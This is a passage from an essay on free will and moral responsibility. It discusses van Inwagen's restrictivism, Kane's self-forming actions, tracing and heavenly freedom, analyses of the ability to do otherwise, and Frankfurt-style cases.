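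Van Inwagen thinks that people can do otherwise only when they face a conflict and find no obvious answer after thinking about it. He describes three kinds of conflict:

- Choices between equally attractive things, like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that stands between two identical piles of hay. He includes choices between things that differ only in ways the person likes equally, such as vanilla and chocolate ice cream.
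- Conflicts between duty or a general policy and what the person feels like doing at the time.
- Choices between values that the person can't measure against each other. Ruth might face one if nursing mattered to her as a vocation and the firm mattered to her out of loyalty to her parents.

On this view Joe, who has every reason to move in with his girlfriend and none against it, probably lacks even the modest power that Steward attributes to him. If he sees no reason to put off the decision, he can't put it off.

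Restrictivism, though defended by a libertarian, also supports the narrowing argument. On this view, Ruth's parents could leave her only one option by completely convincing her that the firm was best. But the strength of their influence would hardly matter, since one good conversation could have the same effect, as could Ruth's own reflection. If settling someone's mind takes away their alternatives, then losing alternatives is an ordinary part of making up one's mind and can't be what is wrong with pressure or indoctrination.

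Most libertarians dislike this conclusion. In *On When the Will is Free*, McCann (1997) says libertarians generally expect freedom to accompany most if not all decisions, and he argues that they can meet van Inwagen's challenge. Dennett was delighted with the conclusion because he thinks a view with this consequence must be wrong. Van Inwagen reports that Dennett responded, "Thank you, Peter, for the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism."

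### Fischer and Ravizza's reply

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza deny that incompatibilists have to accept restrictivism. They first argue for incompatibilism without Rule Beta, using two other principles. Under the fixity of the past, a person can't do something at a given time if, were he to do it, the earlier past would have been different. Under the fixity of the laws, he can't do it if, were he to do it, some actual law of nature would not have held.

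Suppose determinism is true and a man did not go for a walk this morning. If he had gone, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. He couldn't have gone in either case, by the fixity of the past in the first and the fixity of the laws in the second. This argument does not rely on Beta.

Van Inwagen believes that the versions of the Consequence Argument either all succeed or all fail, but it is hard to see where this one uses Beta. The principle that the past is fixed may lead to restrictivism by itself. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* essay describes Alice, who has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She says that she could have pressed it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand. Her past would then have been slightly different, so the principle implies that she couldn't have pressed it at that moment. Van Inwagen would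 say the same. Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge in a note that an incompatibilist might do better with an argument that doesn't rely on such a strong claim about the past. They mention one of van Inwagen's, which is about possible worlds and doesn't use Beta either.

Their other reply does more damage, because it would work even if Beta were valid. They argue that van Inwagen confuses two claims about Nightingale:

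- It is impossible for someone to let the telephone ring on purpose while having no desire to let it ring.
- Someone who has no desire to let the telephone ring is unable to let it ring.

The claim about what is impossible is plausible, since acting on purpose seems to require wanting something. But it doesn't imply the claim about inability, which van Inwagen needs. For example, nobody can sit and stand at the same time, but a man who is sitting can usually stand up.

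Nightingale could let the telephone ring if he could first acquire a desire to do so, and Fischer and Ravizza think he could easily acquire one. He might start to worry that he isn't free, and leave the telephone for five rings to prove that he is. In antiquity, Alexander of Aphrodisias similarly suggested that a wise man might sometimes refrain from a reasonable act just to show his freedom, if a prophet had told him he was bound to do it.

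A critic might object that Fischer and Ravizza have changed the example, because van Inwagen's Nightingale has one desire and theirs has two. They answer that if the man with one desire can acquire the second, then what he could do with both is relevant to what he can do now.

This is convincing if the telephone rings for a minute, but less so for the first half-second. Van Inwagen could also ask whether Nightingale can start worrying about his freedom when he has no reason to. If he can't, the same argument applies one step earlier. If the worry simply comes to him, it isn't obviously within his control. Van Inwagen also lets us suppose that earlier causes guarantee that no reason for ignoring the telephone will enter Nightingale's mind in the next few seconds. Fischer and Ravizza object that this assumes determinism, although restrictivism is supposed to follow without it. But van Inwagen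 needs only those few seconds to be determined, and an incompatibilist who thinks the future is often open can accept that some short stretches of it are not.

Fischer and Ravizza grant that some acts are "unwillable" for a particular person, and that torturing an innocent for money may be one of them, but they deny that this is true of every act a person finds indefensible. As a boy, Saint Augustine stole pears that he didn't want, and he later wrote that he had loved the wrongdoing itself. Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, is disgusted by the idea of murdering an old pawnbroker, and he kills her partly to find out whether he dares. Neither is an exact counterexample to van Inwagen, whose argument is about people with no desire to do the wrong thing. But the cases suggest that thinking an act vile doesn't prevent a person from wanting to do it, and may even be the reason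 they want to.

The philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that a person would have to be insane even to be able to stand and watch while his son was in a burning house, or to punch an agreeable neighbour for no reason. Fischer and Ravizza reply that people can have abilities they never use. A sober woman is able to get drunk, and a driver at a junction is not a bad driver just because she is able to turn down a dirt road through a rubbish tip. This reply seems right about the neighbour but is less persuasive about the son, because a father who said "I could have left him there, but I chose not to" would worry us in a way that the driver doesn't.

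Restrictivism may also be less drastic than it sounds, because conflicts of van Inwagen's three kinds might be common, a point Fischer and Ravizza credit to Carl Ginet and Nancy Schauber. Someone trying to lose weight, for example, can face several in a single morning.

### Luther and the indoctrinated believer

Suppose a closed sect has raised a man from infancy to hold Luther's beliefs with Luther's certainty. His teachers never let him hear opposing views. He stands before the same assembly as Luther and gives the same answer. He couldn't have given any other, and he is glad that he couldn't.

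On Frankfurt's account, this believer is as free as Luther because he is as wholehearted. The account makes freedom of the will depend on how a person's desires fit together, and Frankfurt says the right fit could come from causes outside our control, or even from chance.

One difference is that Luther could apparently change his mind. He was a friar who came to reject much of what the Church had taught him, and at Worms he said that he would recant if Scripture or clear reason convinced him. Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that the freedom to change what one cares about is separate from freedom of action and freedom of the will. Luther seems to have had this freedom, and the believer may not have it, though neither could have recanted that day.

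However, being closed to argument is not always a defect. We would think less of Dennett if a clever lecture could get him to torture someone for a thousand dollars. Many people have also never examined their convictions, although nobody indoctrinated them. Fischer and Ravizza describe Betty, who grew up in a small rural community and absorbed a mild patriotism almost without noticing. On her first trip abroad, an incompetent foreign agent mistakes her for a soldier with secrets to sell and asks her to betray her country, and she refuses at once. It would be strange to deny that she is responsible for refusing, even though she never chose her patriotism and nothing had tested it before.

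Fischer and Ravizza use Betty against van Inwagen, who thinks that people are responsible only if they could have acted differently at some time. Betty's refusal was the obvious thing to do, and no earlier conflict had shaped the loyalty behind it. Luther is an easier case for a libertarian, because his years in the monastery gave him plenty to struggle with. But if that struggle separates him from the indoctrinated believer, he must at some moment in those years have been able to decide differently.

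## The libertarian reply that people form their own characters

Libertarians who hold Luther responsible, even though he couldn't have recanted, usually rely on tracing, which explains responsibility for an unavoidable act by an earlier free act that led to it. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time can't avoid hitting a child, but we blame her because she chose to drink when she knew she might drive. Similarly, a man may be responsible for what his character made him do if he was responsible for his character.

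Robert Kane worked this reply out in most detail. In *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, he bases it on a principle he calls ultimate responsibility. If some cause or motive was sufficient for what a person did, the person must be at least partly responsible for that cause or motive. So if Luther's character was sufficient for his answer, he must have helped to form that character through earlier acts. If his earlier character was sufficient for those acts, he must have helped to form that too, and so on back to his birth and beyond. Kane concludes that the series has to stop at some acts that had no sufficient cause or motive, which he calls self-forming actions. They can be fairly rare, because a person can do a great deal of his own free will from a character he has already formed.

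### The businesswoman in the alley

Kane thinks self-forming actions happen when people are torn between two things that matter to them. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She believes she should stop and call for help, but she is ambitious and feels she can't miss the meeting.

Kane suggests that a conflict like this creates a kind of chaos in the brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in the neurons. The woman is trying at once to choose to help and to choose to go on. Two connected networks of neurons carry these efforts, and each creates noise that hinders the other. She chooses when one network reaches a certain threshold. The past does not determine which network will reach it, but either way she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

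The obvious worry is that chance made the choice for her. Kane answers with the example of a husband who swings his arm at his wife's glass-topped table during a quarrel. Suppose undetermined events in his nerves leave it open whether he will hit the table hard enough to break it. If it breaks, he can't plausibly blame chance. Kane also imagines three assassins who each kill a prime minister, although one had a 50% chance of succeeding, another 80% and another 100%. Nobody would halve the first assassin's sentence, because having less control over whether an attempt succeeds does not make a person less responsible when it does.

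These examples show that people can be responsible for undetermined results. But the husband is responsible for the broken table partly because he was free when he tried to break it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the woman's two efforts can make her choice free only if she made them freely, and that also needs explaining. It is also unclear what it would mean to try to decide to help, rather than to try to decide whether to help. Kane replies that nobody is conscious of making two efforts, and that making them is reasonable when a person is undecided and both motives matter to her. He accepts that only science can show whether human brains contain the right sort of indeterminism.

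Two businesswomen could be exactly alike until the moment of choice, when one stops and the other walks on. Nothing about them beforehand explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Kane admits that a self-forming choice is arbitrary in one sense, because the reasons for it were not conclusive. He compares the person to a novelist halfway through a book who must decide what the heroine does next, when nothing in the story so far dictates it. The comparison is an attractive picture of an open choice, but a novelist can draw on her own character, apart from the heroine's, while the businesswoman has only the divided character she brought to the alley.

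### Self-made and imposed constraints

Kane does not think that undetermined alternatives are enough for freedom. He imagines a world in which God has fixed everyone's motives and purposes, but people sometimes fail by chance to do what they set out to do. An assassin there might miss because his arm twitches. He can do something other than kill his victim, but only by accident, and he can never want anything else. Kane says that such people lack free will. Professor Plum's small chance of collapsing before the murder is the same kind of alternative. A self-forming action requires that the person could have acted either way on purpose, willingly and for a reason.

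This gives libertarians a way to distinguish two constraints that feel the same to the person who has them. Ruth's parents might have brought her up to find nursing shameful, so that at thirty she can't bring herself to apply. Or she might have been torn between nursing and the firm at eighteen, chosen the firm, and lost all interest in hospitals over the next twelve years. In both cases, nursing is now unthinkable for her. On Kane's view, she is responsible for this only if her own choices helped to bring it about, as in the second case.

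Kane's view has an advantage over theories that excuse people only if someone manipulated them. He can excuse both Sally, whose values psychologists replaced, and Natalie, whose values changed in an electromagnetic storm, because neither woman formed her new character. He can also accept that a character is partly self-made and partly imposed, since he asks only that people be partly responsible for the motives they act on. For example, Ruth's parents may have given her a strong sense of duty, and she may have decided at eighteen what to do with it.

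### From a choice to a character

The reply works only if people made the undetermined choices that are supposed to have formed their characters, and Matheson points out that nothing guarantees they did. Luther may have agonised in the monastery, but people who agonise are sometimes just finding out what they already want, which can feel exactly like making an undetermined choice. We don't check for such choices in someone's past before we praise or blame them. Matheson expects that most of us would not change our minds about Luther if we learned that he had never made one.

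A libertarian can answer that responsibility depends on what happened, whether or not anyone can find out. This reply is consistent, but it would mean we seldom know who deserves blame. Betty's case is especially awkward for the libertarian because we do know her history, and no earlier conflict had shaped her patriotism. Kane would have to say either that she is not ultimately responsible for refusing to betray her country, or that some choice we have overlooked made her loyalty her own.

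Even a free choice may not produce the character that follows it. If the businesswoman helps, Kane expects her to become more inclined to help in future. In Matheson's continuation of the story, she agrees to help a stranger restrain the attacker, but the scene is a trap and three people rob her. She decides that everyone is out for themselves and never helps anyone again. In another version, she is robbed but stays generous. Matheson concludes that it is a matter of luck whether a person's character ends up matching her choice, and that she therefore lacks power over how her character is set.

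This seems too strong. It would be harsh to hold the woman responsible for her bitterness because she once tried to help, and a libertarian doesn't have to. But if nobody had robbed her and her choice had made her kinder, her kindness would be no less her own doing just because things could have gone wrong. The 50% assassin could have failed too. An important difference is that the assassin was trying to kill the prime minister, whereas the businesswoman was trying to get help for a stranger and probably gave no thought to what sort of person she would become.

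In 2005, Manuel Vargas turned this difference into a separate objection to tracing. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is callous when he lays off employees. Jeff is callous because at fifteen he set out to become more of a jerk after noticing that jerks were popular with girls. He could not have foreseen then that he would one day lay people off. If people are responsible only for results they could have foreseen, it is hard to see how his teenage decision makes him responsible for how he treats those employees.

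John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff didn't need to foresee the particular episode, because a fifteen-year-old can work out that becoming a jerk will lead to treating people badly. This is a good answer about Jeff, who was deliberately changing his character, but few people do that. Matheson also doubts that libertarians can fully use this reply. Fischer and Tognazzini allow tracing responsibility to any occasion when a person was responding to reasons in the ordinary way, and Jeff must have had thousands of those between fifteen and forty. A libertarian has to trace it to one of the much rarer occasions when Jeff's decision was undetermined, and Jeff must have seen roughly where that decision would lead.

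Matheson also questions whether undetermined decisions make character firmer at all. The psychiatrist in the novel *The Dice Man* starts making his decisions by rolling dice, and each roll widens the range of things he might do, until it includes almost anything. He differs from the businesswoman because he leaves his conflicts to the dice, while she settles hers. But Matheson is right that libertarians rely on a factual claim about how hard choices affect people. *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints* (Tamburro 2014) suggests how the claim might be true. When people act on a reason, they commit themselves to other plans that depend on it, and the reason comes to mind more readily next time. Changing direction later means rearranging everything connected with that reason, which takes time and effort. This fits common experience of habits and careers, though it leaves a change of direction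 possible.

### Campbell on effort

The Glasgow philosopher C. A. Campbell, writing before Kane, also accepted tracing. He thought that when we praise or blame a man who "could no other", we are really judging the past acts that built his character. He also had a reply that doesn't depend on anyone's history. In *Has the Self ‘Free Will’?*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he argues that people are morally responsible only for what they alone determine. This seems to leave people responsible for very little, because nobody chooses their inborn impulses or has much say in where they grow up, and both affect nearly every choice.

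Campbell looked at how people make allowances for others to find what heredity and upbringing leave up to the person. We judge a man from a bad home less severely because he faces more and stronger temptations, and so needs a greater effort to behave as well as his neighbours. If he makes the same effort as they do and still behaves worse, we think he deserves as much credit as they do. Campbell concluded that heredity and upbringing determine how hard it is to do right, but that the decision whether to make the effort depends on the person alone.

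In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, Campbell (1951) uses the same habit of making allowances to argue against Moritz Schlick, a determinist who thought that we hold people responsible when punishment could improve their motives. We have no reason to think that people with bad upbringings respond less well to punishment than anyone else, yet we blame them less. Something other than the usefulness of punishment must therefore guide our blame.

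Suppose Ruth has joined the firm and her father expects her to pay the bribes. Her upbringing has made it very hard to refuse him. On Campbell's view, she can still make the effort to refuse, however unlikely she is to do so. Chest of Books' *Defence Against Charge Of Ignoring The Observable Continuity Of Conduct* defends a similar libertarian position and calls someone who does right against a deeply ingrained habit a "moral hero". Most people are not moral heroes, so a libertarian can predict their behaviour about as well as a determinist can. The two differ only over whether the exceptions are improbable or impossible. If Campbell is right, the narrowing argument's third premise is false for such choices, because pressure could keep lowering Ruth's chance of refusing without ever reducing it to zero.

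Campbell's view covers only conflicts between duty and temptation, so it would not apply to Ruth's choice between teaching and music if she saw nothing moral at stake. It is also hard to believe that the capacity for effort is the one thing upbringing doesn't affect, when parents spend years teaching children to persevere. Campbell could reply that upbringing affects how much effort a person can make, and that whether she makes it is still up to her. But then a temptation might be too strong for even her greatest effort. She would be free to try, and would deserve credit for trying, but she could end up doing only one thing. Campbell's main evidence that people can rise above their characters is the experience of resisting temptation, which, like Scotus's appeal to introspection, proves little about hidden causes.

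### Free in heaven but unable to sin

According to a traditional Christian doctrine, people in heaven have free will but can't sin. Their characters rule out far more than Luther's did. The doctrine looks contradictory if freedom requires being able to do wrong. *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* (Pawl and Timpe 2009) tries to resolve the apparent contradiction by appealing to tracing.

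Pawl and Timpe describe Teresa, who could not now bring herself to swindle a homeless shelter to pay for a luxurious holiday. Character affects which reasons a person sees and how much weight she gives them. As Teresa became more just and less self-indulgent, the holiday mattered less to her and the people in the shelter mattered more, until she saw no good reason to take the money. She could once have become a different sort of person, so she freely made herself unable to take it. Pawl and Timpe think people in heaven have freely made themselves unable to commit any sin in the same way. In a later reply to a critic, they say that this constraint does not count against the freedom of people in heaven because it is internal and those people formed it freely.

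Pawl and Timpe contrast Teresa with Smith, whose wife knows which circumstances would lead him to commit adultery or steal, and always keeps him out of them. Smith never does wrong, but nobody would call him a perfected man, just as nobody would call a coward brave for staying away from the front. His wife has controlled what he does by controlling his circumstances, but his character is no better than before.

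People in heaven have lost every bad option, but they can still choose among good ones. They may sing in the choir or play the harp, and pray for all their godchildren or for one old friend. Pawl and Timpe say that people's characters need not determine these choices, and that some of the choices matter morally because one good act can be better than another. They disagree with James Sennett, who held that the characters people formed on earth determine everything they do in heaven.

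On this theory, whether people are free depends heavily on their history. Suppose God had skipped human history and created everyone already in heaven, just as they would have been after living on earth. The two sets of people would think and act alike, but Pawl and Timpe say that only those who had lived on earth would be free. God could give someone a perfect character directly, but that person would not be free. Anyone who thinks that Luther is freer than the indoctrinated believer should find this reasonable, though it is strange that nothing about the people themselves would reveal the difference.

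Critics have objected that nobody dies with a character so good that they cannot sin. Pawl and Timpe suggest that people could keep forming their characters in purgatory. Tamburro thinks that even the best character only makes sin less likely, and that something else has to make it impossible. Adam, Eve and the Devil had no bad desires when God made them, yet they sinned. Eve's desire to be like God was good, but she acted on it without giving proper weight to her reasons for obeying him.

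Tamburro answers that God steps in when necessary, strengthening some of a person's reasons and suppressing others. This sounds like what the neuroscientists did to Plum, but Tamburro says the difference is that people who accept salvation give permission. They admit that they can't control themselves well enough and ask God to help govern their lives. He compares this to a man who asks a friend to drain his brake fluid so that he can make a false insurance claim. When the man later fails to stop, the failure results from his own choice as well as his friend's. People who never gave permission are therefore a problem, and Tamburro admits that the fate of babies who die is probably the hardest question in theology. He also allows that those who do accept may have only a vague idea of what God will do, which again raises Vargas's point about foreseeing results.

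Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, objects to the whole approach. He agrees that the drunk driver is responsible for hitting the child, but denies that this makes her free when she hits him. An earlier choice may make someone responsible for a later act without making them free when they perform it. He also argues that free choice is valuable only if people can change their minds later. We don't let anyone sign a contract to become a slave, and an election that abolished all future elections would destroy much of the value of voting.

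The comparison with slavery works better against Tamburro than against Pawl and Timpe. A slave who regrets the contract stays a slave against her will, and on Tamburro's account God's influence stops people in heaven from turning back. Teresa, by contrast, has no wish to swindle the shelter, and nobody is stopping her from acquiring one. In *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, Kittle thinks Matheson is mistaken about why free choice is valuable and that his case against inherited freedom is inconclusive. But Kittle argues that a stronger version of that case succeeds. If Kittle is right, libertarians should stop saying that Luther was free at Worms, though they can still say he was responsible there.

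### The first self-forming choice

Even if free choices can build a character, somebody has to make the first one, with a character that heredity and upbringing supplied. Galen Strawson argues that this makes ultimate responsibility impossible, whether or not determinism is true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
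3. To be responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way, for reasons of their own.
4. But they made that choice because of the way they already were, so they must have been responsible for that as well, and so on without end.

Kane designed his theory to stop this regress. If "because" in the first step means that the way a person was fully explains what she did, he can deny that the step is true of self-forming actions. A child torn between owning up and lying has motives for both, and they don't settle which she does. Strawson replies that whatever her existing motives leave unexplained is chance, and that chance can't make her responsible for the result. Kane's examples of the husband and the assassins don't answer this objection, because the people in them already had settled aims when chance affected the outcome.

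Kane says that people are responsible for the efforts behind a self-forming choice partly because their earlier free choices influenced those efforts. That reason doesn't apply to the first such choice, since no free choices came before it. He also points out that people usually endorse the outcome afterwards, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, endorsing an outcome later can't have made a person responsible for it at the time.

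Mele and Kane both give the better answer, that responsibility begins in small degrees. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, and nobody expects him to have created himself first. His decision makes similar ones slightly more likely, later choices build on it, and by adulthood he may have done a good deal to shape how likely he is to act in various ways. This explains why we blame children less than adults, and it makes Strawson's demand for complete self-creation look excessive. It does not refute Strawson, because he denies that the boy has even slight ultimate responsibility, and responsibility of that kind can't build up gradually unless the boy has some to begin with.

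How far this reply applies to Ruth depends on her childhood. If she sometimes had to choose between pleasing her parents and doing what she thought right, and could have gone either way, she helped form the character she had when she joined the firm. But her parents largely decided what she would be torn between, and a more thorough manipulator could plan the conflicts as well. If her parents brought her up so carefully that she was never torn, responsibility for her character can't be traced to earlier free choices of hers.

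## What it means to be able to do otherwise

Suppose Ruth's parents brought her up so carefully that she was never torn about her career, and at eighteen she turns down a place at nursing college. Her friend thinks she could have accepted, since she had the letter and only needed to sign it. Her brother thinks she couldn't have, because her upbringing had ruled out signing it. They may agree on every fact, but the friend means that accepting was possible given the letter and a pen, while the brother also takes Ruth's feelings about nursing as given.

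The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a man called Keyne hands his wallet to a mugger. He could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm and understood what refusing involved. But if we hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life far more than his money, refusing was not an option. Holding a fact fixed means considering only possibilities in which it remains true. The more facts we hold fixed, the fewer options a person has, so it is hard to assess a claim that someone had "only one option" without knowing which facts the speaker is holding fixed.

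According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. Much of the debate about blame therefore depends on what it means to be able to do otherwise. Both compatibilists and incompatibilists have accepted the principle, but they have meant different things by "could".

### Ability, opportunity and all-in possibility

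People usually need both an ability and an opportunity in order to act, and the encyclopedia's example of Wilderness Tim separates the two. Tim is healthy and remembers how to drive, so he has the general ability, but he is stuck miles from the nearest car and has no opportunity to use it. A toddler alone in a car with the keys in the ignition has an opportunity to drive but lacks the ability.

Having a general ability does not mean always succeeding. *Masked Abilities and Manipulation Arguments* (Turyn, 2021) points out that the best baseball players are certainly able to hit home runs, even though they do so in fewer than a tenth of their attempts. Turyn is defending the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, who calls an ability "narrow" if it depends only on what the person is like and "wide" if it also depends on her surroundings. Tim has the narrow ability to drive but not the wide one.

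An act is an all-in possibility if it could happen given the laws of nature and the whole actual past, including the person's psychology. If determinism is true, the only all-in possibilities are the acts people actually perform. All-in possibility can be confused with "all-in ability", which some philosophers use to mean ability together with opportunity. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, treat all-in ability as another name for wide ability and argue that people can have the all-in ability to do otherwise even in a deterministic world.

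Determinism does not threaten general abilities. A woman sitting in silence can still speak French, even if earlier causes guaranteed her silence. Some compatibilists have therefore suggested that responsibility requires only the general ability to do otherwise, but this seems too weak. If Tim's companion were bleeding to death, nobody would blame Tim for failing to drive him to hospital. A sugar cube can dissolve in water, but whether it dissolves is not up to the cube. Schlosser, himself a compatibilist, agrees with incompatibilists on this point in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*.

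People can also be wrong about what they are able to do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Fred feels sure he can resist a cigarette, but his craving is too strong. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist and smokes, though a little effort would have been enough.

### Would have, if she had chosen to

Compatibilists have traditionally explained ability with the conditional analysis. In Schlosser's version, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to (or wanted, intended or tried to). David Hume, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer all defended accounts of this kind. The analysis gives sensible answers in many cases. A prisoner would remain in his cell even if he chose to leave, so he is unable to leave. Ruth would have gone to nursing college if she had chosen to, so she was able to go. That conditional could be true even if the past had determined that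 she would not choose to go.

In the standard counterexample, a hypnotist has made someone unwilling to go for a walk. He would go if he wanted to, so the analysis implies that he is able to go. But Knowles (2025) observes in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that he isn't free to go, because he isn't free to want to. Schlosser discusses a man so terrified of spiders that he can't choose to pick one up, although he would easily manage it if he chose to. Another case is a woman in a coma. If she chose to eat her breakfast, she would have to be awake, and she would then eat it, so the analysis seems to imply that she is able to eat it now.

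Adding that the person must also be able to choose doesn't solve the problem if we explain that ability in the same way. It would mean that she would choose if she chose to choose, and we would then have to ask whether she could choose to choose. The analysis also fails because a person can be able to do something even when it is false that she would do it if she tried. J. L. Austin pointed out that a good golfer who misses an easy putt could have holed it, yet it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because she did try.

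Schlosser responds to Austin by giving up the "only if" half of the analysis. He offers conditions that are enough for being able to do something, without claiming that everyone who is able must meet them:

- The act is in the person's repertoire, meaning roughly that she has the general ability to do it.
- She would do it if she intended to, because she intended to.
- She is able to intend to do it.

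He says she is able to intend an action if forming that intention is in her repertoire and she responds to reasons fairly consistently. In a range of similar situations where she had reason to act that way, she would intend to do so for that reason. Nobody has to choose their reasons, so there is no regress.

The woman in the coma and the man who fears spiders do not meet these conditions, because she can't form intentions at all and he can't form the one he needs. The hypnotised man presumably fails for the same reason. Professor Plum is a harder case, because even the manipulated Plum would have spared White if he had received a large pay rise. He can form the intention to spare someone, and he responds to reasons in a fairly regular way, so he seems to meet Schlosser's conditions. Schlosser can deal with influences that stop a person's judgment from working, but it is less clear that he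 can deal with one that leaves it working and changes the result.

### Leaving a gap where the person's will would be

Knowles thinks compatibilists should give up the conditional analysis and say more carefully what they hold fixed. Suppose we want to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy. We begin with the flavours on sale, which are his options, and then use his tastes to work out which he will pick. His love of chocolate helps explain why he chooses it, but it doesn't stop vanilla from being one of his options.

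Generalising from this, Knowles says we should test whether someone could have done otherwise by holding fixed everything about her situation except her will, where we leave a gap. Her will includes her character, values and aims as well as what she wants at the time. Everything else counts as external, including facts about her own body and mind such as how fast she can run or do sums. If she could have acted differently with all of that fixed, she had what Knowles calls a gap-agential possibility of doing otherwise. Luther had one, because a man with other convictions could have stood in the same hall and recanted. On this view, a person's character doesn't take away her alternatives the way external compulsion does.

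The main argument for the proposal is about excuses. A prisoner who misses his daughter's wedding can say that anybody in that cell, however devoted, would have missed it too, so his absence doesn't reflect badly on him. If a thief tries the same excuse but includes his own greed among the circumstances, he is saying that anyone exactly like him would have stolen the money. Knowles thinks this sounds more like a confession than an excuse.

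This explains very well why we excuse the prisoner, but it works less well for threats. A robber's gun is external, but it moves his victim only because she wants to live, and that desire belongs to her will. If we hold the gun fixed and leave her desires open, she could have refused, as a reckless or very brave person might. So an ordinary threat doesn't remove the alternative of refusing, in Knowles's sense. That is reasonable, since most threats make refusal unacceptable rather than impossible. But the victim then needs a different excuse from the prisoner's, such as that it was reasonable to give in.

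Incompatibilists can object that if determinism is true, the state of the world before anyone was born fixes everyone's present desires. That state is external, so holding external facts fixed would fix the desires too. Knowles replies that whatever justifies leaving a person's desires open also justifies leaving enough of the distant past open that it doesn't settle them. Incompatibilists will feel that this sets aside the facts that worried them. Knowles answers that we have no special reason to count all-in possibility as the real kind. If possibilities became more real as we held more facts fixed, we ought to hold the future fixed as well, and then only what actually happens would be possible.

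That is a good reply to anyone who assumes without argument that all-in possibility is what matters, but it doesn't show that blame is fair without such possibility. Thomas Reid considered the ancient saying that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Taken literally, he said, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. Knowles finds it contradictory to say that an act shows someone to be wicked but that we can't blame him for it. Yet people say this sort of thing about a cruel man with a terrible childhood, and they don't seem to be contradicting themselves.

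### Influences that work through desires

Manipulation is the hardest case for Knowles because it comes from outside a person but works by changing the person's own desires. If an implanted desire counted as part of the person's will, we would have to leave it open like any other desire, and the hypnotised man would be free to go for his walk. Knowles therefore counts desires that come from hypnosis, brainwashing or a brain implant as external, since they hide the person's true nature instead of expressing it. He says the same of many compulsions, so Luke's agoraphobia can take away his option of going outside even though it is in his own mind. A kleptomaniac whose stealing did express who he was would not have this excuse.

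Turyn uses a similar idea to defend Vihvelin. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping keeps it from breaking. Philosophers say the wrapping "masks" the glass's fragility. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to reason when they interfere with him directly, whereas nothing masks it when he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. When a community trains Plum to be selfish, Turyn thinks whether the training masks this ability depends on the details.

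The details matter because a preference can be masked only if it already exists. If Ruth had liked the idea of nursing at fourteen and her parents had shamed her out of it, we could say that the shame masked what she really wanted. But if they started when she was two, there may have been no earlier preference to mask. Knowles accepts this kind of result for causes that operate before birth, which he says can't interfere with a person's true nature because she doesn't have one yet. He would presumably say that Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote, could have done otherwise. So on this proposal, manipulation excuses people when it comes late but may not when it comes early enough to shape everything they care about, although many people would expect early manipulation to be worse.

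Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a murderer's values, falls between these cases. On the first afternoon, we would naturally say that the cruelty isn't really hers. This becomes harder to believe if she lives with it for thirty years and builds a life around it, even though nobody has removed the influence.

Sekatskaya and Schurz face a related difficulty, since they require free actions to fit the agent's "personality frame", which a thorough manipulator could also change. Knowles admits that he has no account of the true self, but adds that everyone needs one, because everyone agrees that implanted desires don't represent the person who has them. He needs one more urgently, however, because without it he often can't say whether a manipulated person had an alternative.

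### The unseen intervener

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argues that we don't need to settle what "could have done otherwise" means, because responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise in any sense. His example of a reasonable man who would have given in to a threat was open to the objection that the man could still have defied it, so he changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will make him decide to do what Black wants.

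Frankfurt lets the reader choose Black's method. It could be a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's nerves, so long as the reader agrees that it would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thinks that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not existed. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black, so it would be strange to excuse him because of something that had no effect on him.

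Frankfurt concludes that the principle of alternative possibilities is false. He thinks an excuse must explain why the person acted, so he replaces the principle with a new one, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Someone who also acted because he really wanted to may therefore still be responsible. Without the word "only", Frankfurt says, the new principle would excuse everyone in a deterministic world, given the usual incompatibilist assumption that people there can't do otherwise.

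The most influential objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide the wrong way. Suppose Black stays idle because he sees a sign that Jones will decide the right way. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier has determined what Jones does, and a libertarian will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently after Black saw the sign. Either way, the example doesn't give a libertarian a clear case of someone who is responsible but has no alternative.

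Derk Pereboom tries to avoid this problem with the example of a man who is thinking of cheating on his taxes. The man can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, though even then he might cheat. A neuroscientist has fitted him with a device that would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him, but none does, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determined that the reason would not occur to him, so a libertarian can't easily say that his choice was determined. Yet he could not have chosen to be honest without first setting off the device. Other defenders of Frankfurt imagine that Black has blocked every pathway in Jones's brain except the one he happens to use. Critics reply that it is hard to see how leaving only one pathway open differs from determining the choice.

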